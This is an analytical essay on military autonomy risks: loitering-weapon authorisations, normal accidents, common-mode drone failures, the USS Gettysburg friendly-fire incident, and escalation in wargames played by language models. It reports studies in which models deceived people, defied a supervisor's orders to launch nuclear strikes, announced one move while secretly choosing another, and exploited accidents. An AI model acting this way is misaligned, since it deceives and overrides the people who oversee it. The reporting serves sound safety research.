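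The calculation assumes that the drone can fire when it receives no reply from the operator. If it cannot fire without a "yes", a drone that kills the operator or destroys the tower gets no further approvals and scores no further points. Whether the drone can fire without a reply therefore matters more in this story than the size of the penalties.

### An authorisation that outlives its facts

A commander authorises an attack based on facts that may change before the weapon strikes. This is a particular risk with loitering weapons, drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

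In this invented example, a unit releases such a weapon at 14:00 against military trucks near a depot. The permitted area is a 10-by-10-kilometre square, and reconnaissance shows no civilians in it. The weapon arrives at 14:15 and can search until 16:00. At 14:20 the enemy jams the radio link. At 14:50 families fleeing a nearby town enter the area in trucks of the same model as the military ones. The operators see them on another drone's video but cannot contact the weapon. At 15:10 it attacks one of the families' trucks on a road three kilometres from the depot.

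The weapon recognised the right type of truck, in the right area and within the permitted time. The authorisation was reasonable at 14:00 but no longer matched the facts after 14:50. Any of three tighter limits would have prevented this attack.

| Limit | Tighter setting | Why it prevents the attack | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Authorisation ends 30 minutes after launch | It ends at 14:30, before the families arrive | 15 minutes of searching instead of 105 |
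| Area | 2 by 2 kilometres, centred on the depot | The road is outside the square | A truck leaving the depot at 30 km/h is out of reach in about two minutes |
| Target type | Tracked armoured vehicles only | The families are in trucks | The weapon spares army trucks, even those full of ammunition |

None of these limits would work in every case. The families could have driven past the depot at 14:25, and the limit on target type works only if the software can tell trucks from armoured vehicles.

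A rough measure of the danger is the search area multiplied by the search time. The original settings give 100 square kilometres times 1.75 hours, or 175. The tighter time and area limits together give 4 times 0.25, or 1. If civilians are equally likely to appear anywhere and at any time, the weapon is 175 times less likely to meet them under the tighter limits. But if the enemy's trucks could also be anywhere, the chance of finding them falls about as steeply. Tight limits therefore have little effect on the chance of finding the target when the commander knows where it is, but greatly reduce that chance when the weapon has to search for it.

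The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires training and procedures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must stop or ask an operator. Scharre (2023) notes that the earlier version limited only the time, and he considers the new version's "sufficient confidence" weaker than the old version's "ensure".

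The rule might not have saved the families. The weapon attacked within the time and area the commander had chosen, so nothing in its settings prevented the attack. It also could not have requested confirmation from an operator, because the link was jammed.

### Weapons that nobody can call back

ARI considers jammed or broken communications the strongest case for autonomy. An enemy will try to cut the link when the weapon matters most. If every drone aborts its mission when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat a whole attack with jammers, even if the army has spent billions on drones. A drone that can continue by itself still completes its mission. Armies already use many weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells.

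But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a point that a person has chosen. The loitering weapon in the example searches for up to 105 minutes and itself selects the truck, so the facts have far more time to change. ARI answers its own argument by saying that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is highest in these conditions, because people have given up control and cannot take back the order. It concludes that the arguments for and against autonomy without a link rest on the same facts.

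The risk depends heavily on how quickly the facts can change where the weapon is used. Scharre accepts that armed forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under water if no civilians were present and the time and area were sufficiently restricted. Using such a weapon on a road that refugees might take would be much riskier.

Between aborting and continuing the search, there are other options. The weapon could finish an attack that a person had already approved but select no new target. In the example, this would have spared the families, and the enemy still could not have saved a truck by jamming in the last seconds. Or the weapon could search for only ten minutes after losing contact. This would also have prevented the attack, because the authorisation would have ended at 14:30, but an enemy who knew the rule could wait ten minutes and then move.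 Even a weapon that aborts has to go somewhere, and the case of the idle boats showed that stopping is not always safe.

Limits on area also work only if the weapon calculates its position correctly. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones on their way to targets in Russia hit a fuel depot in Latvia, about 40 kilometres from the Russian border. They damaged four empty tanks but injured nobody. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister blamed Russian electronic warfare for deliberately diverting the drones. If Russia did this by sending false navigation signals, a drone could have calculated that it was still over Russia when it was over Latvia, and an area limit based on the same signals would not have stopped it.

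The cause is less certain in other cases. Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times by early December 2026, and six had fallen in the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Defence Minister Martin Herem said the possible causes were human or technical errors in setting the routes and interference by Russian air defences. He added that thousands of drones had attacked nearby targets in Russia over the same period, so only a small share went astray. Still, NATO scrambled jets in November after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace in one night, as Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*.

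### Small permissions that add up

A series of steps, each of them permitted, can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. Suppose a surveillance program searches for launchers within 5 kilometres of a base and may extend this radius by 10 per cent after every hour without a find. Each extension looks harmless, but after ten hours the radius is about 13 kilometres and the search area has grown from 79 to about 530 square kilometres. The larger area may include a town that the commander meant to leave out.

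The rules for each step can also come from different offices. One office allows software to list every phone that has been in contact with a suspect, another allows drones to follow the phones on the list, and a third allows commanders to treat people whom drones are following as likely fighters. Each office may have a good reason for its rule, but together the rules could lead commanders to target a suspect's plumber.

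A good check compares the current state with what the commander originally approved, and stops the software at a fixed limit, such as twice the original area. Comparing each step only with the one before it will not reveal the problem, because the differences are small. The limit reduces flexibility somewhat, because the software must wait for a new decision even when a further extension would be reasonable.

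### Language-model agents in planning software

Palantir now offers agents within Maven, and they could make each of these instruction errors more likely. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. In an older demonstration, an analyst asked an assistant for courses of action and then carried out parts of the plan from the same screen.

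Older planning software usually requires exact entries and returns an error if a field is empty. A language model accepts "clear the road by tonight" and can fill in what is missing, such as which road, how far along it, and whether to clear it of mines, vehicles or people. This saves time when the guesses are right, but a plan based on a wrong guess may look just as complete, and the commander may not notice that the model filled in details.

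Agents may also drop conditions from an order as they pass it along, the way hedges disappeared in the relay experiment described earlier. "Strike the depot at grid 41, but only while the workers are away" could become "strike the depot at grid 41". That experiment did not use military orders, so it does not show how often this would happen in a planning cell. Putting dates and conditions in fixed fields would be safer than including them in a sentence that each agent rewrites.

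In some experiments, language models have also disobeyed orders outright. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, summarise a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models in simulated settings. Some of the models deceived people without being told to, and launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not remove the problem. The study included models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and a simulation can encourage dramatic choices. The result is a reason to test current agents in realistic planning tasks, but it does not show how often they would behave this way.

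Since people approve Maven's strikes, an agent's misunderstanding would first affect the options on the commander's screen. Before a plan goes forward, the software could show the original order next to the agent's version and mark everything the agent added. The commander could then correct a wrong guess in seconds, before other staff build on it.

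## Accidents from tightly linked systems and faults shared by many units

When many parts of a system depend on one another, several small faults can combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is going wrong. The American sociologist Charles Perrow called such events normal accidents. He meant that certain systems will produce them sooner or later, however careful the people who run them are, not that they happen often.

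### Perrow's theory

Perrow's theory concerns systems, such as nuclear power stations, that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. Tight coupling means that the links between steps are so quick or direct that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so when one station stops, everyone can see why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so most mistakes there don't need immediate correction.

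Scharre retells Perrow's best-known example, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but they depended on a valve that someone had left closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, but then it stuck open and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

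Each of these faults was preventable, but it is hard to test for all the ways faults can combine. In a system of 100 parts, testers can check every part and perhaps all 4,950 pairs, but there are 161,700 ways for three parts to fail together. Extra safety devices help only up to a point, because each is one more part that can fail, as the relief valve did.

Heavy use also makes rare events likely. Scharre warns that officials might approve a weapon with a 1-in-10,000 chance of attacking its own side at each encounter. In a campaign with two million encounters, that weapon would attack its own side about 200 times.

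Perrow accepted that better design and training reduce accidents, but he thought they would never be enough for some systems. In his view, people had to live with the risk of those systems, shut them down or radically redesign them.

### The case for high reliability

Other researchers, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), studied organisations that run dangerous, tightly coupled systems and rarely have accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* describes flight operations on US aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck among fuel and live bombs. The researchers agreed that experience supported Perrow's argument, but carriers seemed to be an exception, and they wanted to know why.

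Part of their answer is that even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck has a duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Nobody punishes a sailor who turns out to be wrong. In Perrow's terms, this rule loosens the coupling, because it creates a pause that the machinery does not provide.

Constant training also matters. Almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months, so nearly everyone is teaching one job while learning another. Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to be harmful but concluded that it also protected the ship, since newcomers question routines that an older crew might follow carelessly. The training needs time at sea, and when the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

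The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. Better aircraft and the angled flight deck presumably account for much of this improvement, so the figures do not measure what the working practices achieved. The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, allows a cleaner comparison. The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, but only one, which SUBSAFE had not certified, in the next 40 years.

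The two theories conflict less than they seem to, because an organisation can have very few accidents and still have one eventually. The practical disagreement is over whether an armed force can rely on good practice to keep a dangerous system safe. Scharre doubts that it can for autonomous weapons in general, because submariners are a small, specialised community and many armed forces would have to match their standard. The carrier rule also depends on a sailor who can see the danger and stop the work, but nobody can stop a drone that has lost its link.

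Reliability in one part of an organisation may not extend to the whole. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later academic book, notes that the original research covered units such as flight operations, not the entire ship or fleet. APSF (2003), an anaesthesia patient-safety newsletter, drew on the same research to argue that a naval battle group is reliable only if the carrier, its aircraft and its escorts share information and act together.

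### Damage before a person regains control

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons in 2016. He compares weapons by their damage potential, meaning the harm a failing weapon could do before an operator corrects it or it stops by itself. This depends on the time a correction takes, the warhead, the kind of target, the speed of attack, the ammunition and the area the weapon can reach.

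Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone carries eight missiles, can fire one every five minutes, and starts to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones. If a person must approve each shot, they may wrongly approve the first, but seeing its result can stop them from approving a second. If the drone fires without approval and a supervisor needs 15 minutes to notice the problem and stop it, the drone can make about three wrong attacks. If the supervisor has no link to the drone, it can make all eight.

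The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. Israel's Harpy can search for radars for more than two and a half hours, so with the same recognition fault it would have many more chances to pick a wrong target. Each of these weapons can hit only one target, but a reusable autonomous drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. Scharre concludes that autonomy raises the possible damage even where it makes each failure less likely.

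He compares the human operator to a stock exchange's circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices fall too fast, because each approval separates one attack from the next. An operator can sometimes prevent even the first mistake. In April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple and steered the bomb into an empty field.

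Requiring a human to approve each shot can stop a repeated error only if the operator has time to learn that one shot was wrong before the next is fired. Remote supervision is also weaker than supervision on site. A ship's crew can physically disable a malfunctioning gun, but a remote supervisor depends on software, and the same fault or cyber attack may disable both the weapon's decision-making and the command to stop it.

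### One thousand drones

A common-mode failure is one in which a single cause disables or misleads many units, or many checks, at once. In an example with invented numbers, a force sends out 1,000 drones, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about ten drones fail in each operation. More than 20 fail in fewer than two operations out of every 1,000, so a commander can cover the losses by sending a few spares.

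Now suppose that the only possible failure is a software fault that all the drones share, with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in any operation. On average, all 1,000 drones fail in one operation out of 100, and none fail in the rest. The average is still ten failures per operation, but no reasonable number of spares would help. If failing means attacking the wrong target, the worst case is 1,000 wrongful attacks in a single operation.

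| Arrangement | Average failures | None fail | Half fail | All fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent drones | 10 | 1 in 23,000 | Practically never | Practically never |
| One fault shared by all | 10 | 99% | Never | 1% |
| Two groups of 500, each with its own shared fault | 10 | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |

Dividing the force between two unrelated designs makes total failure 100 times less likely, but it almost doubles the chance of some failure, usually of half the force. A commander who needs at least 400 drones should therefore use two designs, while one who needs all 1,000 would be better off with a single design.

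A perfect exercise with 1,000 drones does not prove that they are safe, because drones with a shared fault will usually perform perfectly too. A thousand drones flying over the same desert on the same day meet much the same conditions, so together they provide roughly one test of the shared fault.

Most real forces would have both independent and shared failures. If each of 1,000 drones had a 0.9 per cent chance of failing by itself in an operation, and the shared fault had a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing, the force would lose about nine drones in almost every operation. Its records would look like those of a force with only independent failures until the shared fault appeared and every drone failed.

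In practice, nobody would know that the probability was 0.1 per cent. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In war, a shared fault also may not appear at random, because an enemy who discovers it can wait to exploit it until it will do the most damage.

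### Where shared faults come from

Copies of a program contain the same errors. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorously tested software has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so at that rate every aircraft with the same software would share between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. Copies of a trained model also share faults. If the model cannot recognise tanks in snow, every drone that uses it will have trouble as soon as it snows. An update can fix or introduce such a fault in every unit overnight.

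When many units share a fault, the same conditions can trigger it in all of them at once. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the International Date Line, according to a retired Air Force general whom Scharre cites. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the crossing. A wrong map or a false navigation signal could also mislead a whole formation.

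Backups can share a weakness too. The Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators when a tsunami struck in 2011. Waves more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot flood walls, and the water knocked out 12 of the generators.

Scharre argues that differences between people protect against mass failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. This is true of slips and odd judgements, but less true of mistakes that come from shared training. Every Patriot crew in 2003 had learned to trust the same software, so all of them were prone to act on its errors.

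### One supplier of language models

The Pentagon acknowledged this kind of dependence in May 2026, when Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning Anthropic (Washington Technology, *Pentagon will 'never again' rely on a single AI provider, official says*, 2026). He could not simply turn on other models, because putting one on a classified network takes a lot of work.

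His phrase slightly overstates the case, because in February Defense One (2026) counted two large language models on the classified networks, though only Claude was among the most capable. Claude's failure also would not have directly set off or disabled any weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that the department used it more like a chatbot than an independent agent and that it was not connected to weapons. But analysts throughout the department could have lost the tool on the same day.

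Michael described that fear in March. Fortune (2026) reported that after the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, he wondered what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the next fight. He is a party to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so his account of the danger also serves his side. The dispute still showed that a contract can cause a common-mode failure. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, it threatened every user's access at once, although nothing was wrong with the software.

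The department has since made agreements with eight AI developers. This protects it against the loss of one supplier, but only if staff have already installed the alternatives and practised switching to them. It offers less protection against wrong answers, because models from different makers can miss the same errors, as the experiment with financial reports showed.

### USS Gettysburg

An accident in the Red Sea can be used to test these ideas. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group. On 21 December, a few hours after attacking the Houthi movement in Yemen, the group was defending itself against Houthi drones and cruise missiles. Just before 11.30 p.m. GMT, Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier. The two men in the first jet ejected and survived. The second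 missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later and summarised it in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Several systems should have told the cruiser that the jets were friendly:

- Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft automatically share their positions and identities, had been unreliable for weeks. It failed for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).
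- The ship's IFF (friend-or-foe) equipment had failed about eleven times a day in the previous week. Shukla, in *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an analysis by an Indian Air Force officer, adds that it failed five times in the last five hours and that the ship did not report this to the rest of the group.
- The ship's own radar had reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar as well.

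The crew thought all friendly aircraft had already landed and did not know the IFF was faulty. They had few other ways to find out. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had taken no part in planning the strike, as The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports.

According to Shukla's chronology, the ship detected the two jets at 11.23 p.m., announced the first shot a minute later, and fired again about 40 seconds after that. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's watch officer, who had the authority to halt the firing, did not order a halt for almost five minutes.

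### What the machines did and what people did

Software tracked the jets, sent the IFF signals, processed any replies and exchanged data with other ships and aircraft. After each launch, automatic guidance steered the missile. But people decided to fire. Two officers and the captain took part in that decision, and the captain was responsible for it. In the second Patriot accident of 2003, by contrast, the launcher fired by itself. The accounts of the investigation do not mention any trained AI model or specify whether software or a sailor first labelled the jets as missiles.

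People had also left the faults unreported, sent the cruiser into battle with little joint practice, and failed to intervene. Investigators concluded that crews across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

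Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, puts more of the blame on the software. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the investigation came out, he explains that Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before any shot and will not fire if the target gives a valid reply. The crew also relied on IFF to identify aircraft, so one fault could defeat both safeguards. Eyer also wrote that one operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the report got stuck in the computer. The Navy has confirmed faults in the IFF software, but the button story depends on Eyer's unnamed sources.

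A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not only on Gettysburg, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software since the accident. More than 30 of its warships had fought in the region, but no others are known to have shot down a friendly jet. Unlike the fault in the drone example, which strikes every unit at once, this one therefore made the same accident possible on many ships, and local conditions, such as the helicopter landing and the missing flight plan, made it happen on one.

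Human approval, Scharre's circuit breaker, worked poorly here. It did not prevent the second shot, because 40 seconds was too little time for the crew to learn that the first had hit a friendly aircraft. Human control may have limited the damage afterward, when the ship tracked a third Super Hornet, though the accounts do not explain why the crew did not fire at it.

### Which theory fits better

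Perrow's theory explains the pace of the accident and how unrelated events combined. No designer would expect a helicopter landing to help cause a missile launch. The investigators concluded that the accident was preventable, but this does not refute him, since Three Mile Island was preventable too. However, this defence makes his theory hard to test, because supporters can call any accident normal once it has happened and can explain a long run without accidents by saying that not enough time has passed.

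High-reliability theory explains more of what went wrong on Gettysburg. The main faults were known problems rather than hidden interactions. Sailors had recorded the IFF failures in a logbook, and officers knew how rarely the ships had trained together. According to Eyer, someone on the carrier said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. A deck crew member with the same doubt would have had a duty to stop everything, whereas in air defence the cruiser could fire unless a superior stopped it.

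The same deployment also shows that good practice can erode, even on carrier flight decks, where Rochlin and colleagues had found high reliability almost forty years earlier. On 6 May 2025 the Truman lost another Super Hornet when an arresting cable, which stops a jet as it lands, failed. Sailors had reassembled the gear incorrectly that morning, and investigators blamed poor maintenance and training, understaffing and fatigue from the pace of operations.

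## Escalation that no one ordered

The missile that Gettysburg fired in December 2024 hit an American jet, so nobody shot back. If the jet had been Iranian, Iran might have fired back, and a mistake could have started a war. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict becomes more violent, spreads or draws in more countries without any leader on either side intending it. Some specialists use "inadvertent" only when someone intended the act but not its effect, and call other cases "accidental". The broader definition suits automation better, because it is often unclear whether anyone intended the first act.

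Automation could cause such escalation in three ways. Automated forces may react to each other faster than people can stop them, one side may mistake an accident for a deliberate attack, or AI advice may push leaders towards force.

### The reaction multiplier

Suppose two navies set their defences to answer any hostile act, and each answer is m times as strong as the act that provoked it, where m is the reaction multiplier. Answer number n is then mⁿ times as strong as the first act, so the exchange grows if m is above one and dies out if it is below one. If m is 1.2, the tenth answer is about 6.2 times as strong as the first act, and if m is 0.8, it is about 0.11 times as strong. (These numbers are invented, and "strength" could mean missiles fired or damage done.) Even an exchange that dies out does harm, since the first act and the ten answers add up to about 4.6 times the first act when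 m is 0.8, compared with about 32 times when m is 1.2.

The two sides can have different multipliers, and the exchange grows only if their product is above one. If one navy's multiplier is 1.2 and the other's is 0.8, the exchange will not spiral, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96. One side can therefore stop a spiral alone if it accepts hitting back less hard than it was hit.

The multiplier depends partly on the orders forces have received and on how each side sees the other. If both sides overestimate every hostile act by a fifth and try to answer in kind, the multiplier is 1.2, although each believes it is only matching the other. It also depends on what a state could lose by waiting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities, the nuclear forces that would survive an enemy's first attack.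 A government can wait for better information if it trusts its submarines to survive, but has a reason to fire its missiles early if it fears losing them.

During the Cold War, no local war between allies of the superpowers grew into war between the superpowers themselves. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute this to direct communication, nuclear limits both sides recognised, and having hours to decide. The superpowers could also restrain the forces they backed, or deny responsibility for them. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to weaken some of these protections, although they accept it could also provide better tools for managing crises.

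Speed removes the time in which people could lower the multiplier, though it does not raise the multiplier itself. Suppose leaders need 30 minutes to learn of an exchange, agree on a response and change their forces' orders. If each answer takes an hour, they can step in before the first one. If each takes three minutes, there will be ten answers before they can step in, and with a multiplier of 1.2 the exchange will have grown sixfold. At 30 seconds each, there would be 60 answers and growth by a factor of more than 50,000. In practice, both sides would fire everything within range. With a multiplier of 0.8, greater speed would only make the exchange fade sooner.

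### The Flash Crash

This is tight coupling between opponents, and neither can inspect the other's half of the system. The usual comparison is with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" for the military equivalent that some analysts fear.

According to the official report that Scharre summarises, the crash began when an automated program made a large sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell far faster than people can, then reacted, and prices plunged. Others have disputed this account. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him significantly responsible for one of the conditions behind the crash. Independent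 researchers point to several causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

Armed forces and trading firms both keep their programs secret from rivals, so nobody can test beforehand how two rival programs will interact. Rivals can also manipulate a program if its reactions are predictable. A trader can place orders to make other firms' programs sell, and a navy could send a cheap drone towards enemy ships to make their defences fire.

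The spiral is harder to stop in war than in markets, which have a common regulator. After 2010, American regulators introduced measures such as circuit breakers to halt trading, and on one day in August 2015 exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them. Nobody can impose a halt on two warring states. Each could build a pause into its own weapons, but it would fear that the enemy would keep shooting. A navy also cannot undo the sinking of a ship the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade.

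War is also slower than trading in some ways. A missile may take minutes to reach its target, and a ship carries a limited number of missiles. Escalation within seconds is therefore easier to imagine with cyber attacks or jamming than with missiles. A missile exchange might leave people a little time to intervene.

### Automated forces in a wargame

Yuna Wong's team at RAND, an American research institute, ran a wargame to find out whether automated decisions made at machine speed would lead to escalation at the same speed. In a wargame, people play the two sides of a conflict. In this scenario, which Wong describes in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

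Wong recalls that in this game the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, RAND's report on the game, attributes the inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. To show resolve, the players had also changed how independently their systems could act. Signaling this way is risky because handing more decisions to machines removes a chance to stop the exchange. According to the report, machines will probably also be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

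A single exploratory game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is. Its designers decided how the imaginary weapons would react, so different assumptions could have led to less escalation.

### When only machines are lost

Uncrewed systems might instead restrain a conflict, because a government can accept the loss of a drone more easily than the death of a pilot. Before the game, Wong's team speculated that robots might destroy each other without anyone caring or even noticing. The game moved past that stage too quickly to test the idea fully, but the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", she says. This suggests that players responded less strongly to losses while only machines were being destroyed.

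In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. President Donald Trump said afterwards that he had called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes before it was due, because killing an estimated 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. That decision would have been much harder if a crew had died, but even without any deaths the shootdown nearly led to a strike.

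Both sides may also take more risks when an aircraft carries no crew. A commander may send a drone where no pilot would be allowed to go, and the enemy may be more willing to shoot it down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five attacks on crewed aircraft leads to retaliation, compared with one in twenty attacks on drones. Replacing the aircraft with drones reduces retaliation only if the drones attract fewer than four times as many attacks. RAND's report also suggests that crewed systems may deter an enemy better, presumably because an attack on them is more likely to bring a response.

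### Accidents that look like attacks

The government that owns a weapon may know that a strike was accidental, but the victims see only the strike. An apology may not convince them, since a government that had attacked on purpose could offer the same one. Automation makes this harder because the owner may need days to find out why the system fired.

Victims may also forgive a machine's mistake less readily than a person's. Research reported by Just Security suggests that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a human error, such as an accidental shoot-down, in order to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". The finding presumably concerns hypothetical crises, and real leaders might care more about the number of dead than about who or what made the mistake. Losing a drone may anger a state less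 than losing a pilot, but if the finding holds, using autonomous drones could still make escalation more likely when one kills someone by mistake.

### Language models as national leaders

AI advice could lead to escalation even if no weapon fires by itself. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But language models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders receive.

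*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of one language model each led an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

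All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over a whole game. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. Some scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario and none of GPT-4's, but 7 per cent of those of GPT-4-Base, a version without the usual safety training. One of its justifications ended, "We have it! Let's use it." These models are several generations old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

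In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether users could reduce the escalation. They changed the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and separately added short instructions to the prompt.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
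| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose Mistral as a hard test because they expected it to escalate faster than the models in the 2024 experiment. GPT-3.5 had averaged 20.87 in the same scenario, so if the scores are comparable, Mistral did not escalate faster. They did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand could have scored very well. A low temperature makes a model more consistent, which helps only if its most likely answer is cautious.

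### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

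At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland, in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against the other models, it lost every game without a deadline but won 75 per cent of those with one. Testing it only without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it was. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

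The games also included occasional accidents, in which the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and only the side that had made the move knew it was unintended. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of an accident. In one of those two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets, and the simulation turned them into an all-out attack. Some models treated their own accidents as useful. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the rival might now believe GPT-5.2 was willing to escalate unpredictably.

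### Whether the models or the games cause the escalation

No armed force is known to let a language model command its nuclear weapons, and a model in a game has much less information than a real government would. A game can also reward aggression. Each of Payne's games had a winner, and some scenarios included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Conceding would have brought a player in those scenarios closer to defeat, and the player had no real population to protect.

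League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, give some evidence for this objection. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own aims and could write any move they liked. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim to have settled the matter, but their result fits Elbaum and Panter's finding that a single added instruction made the players less violent.

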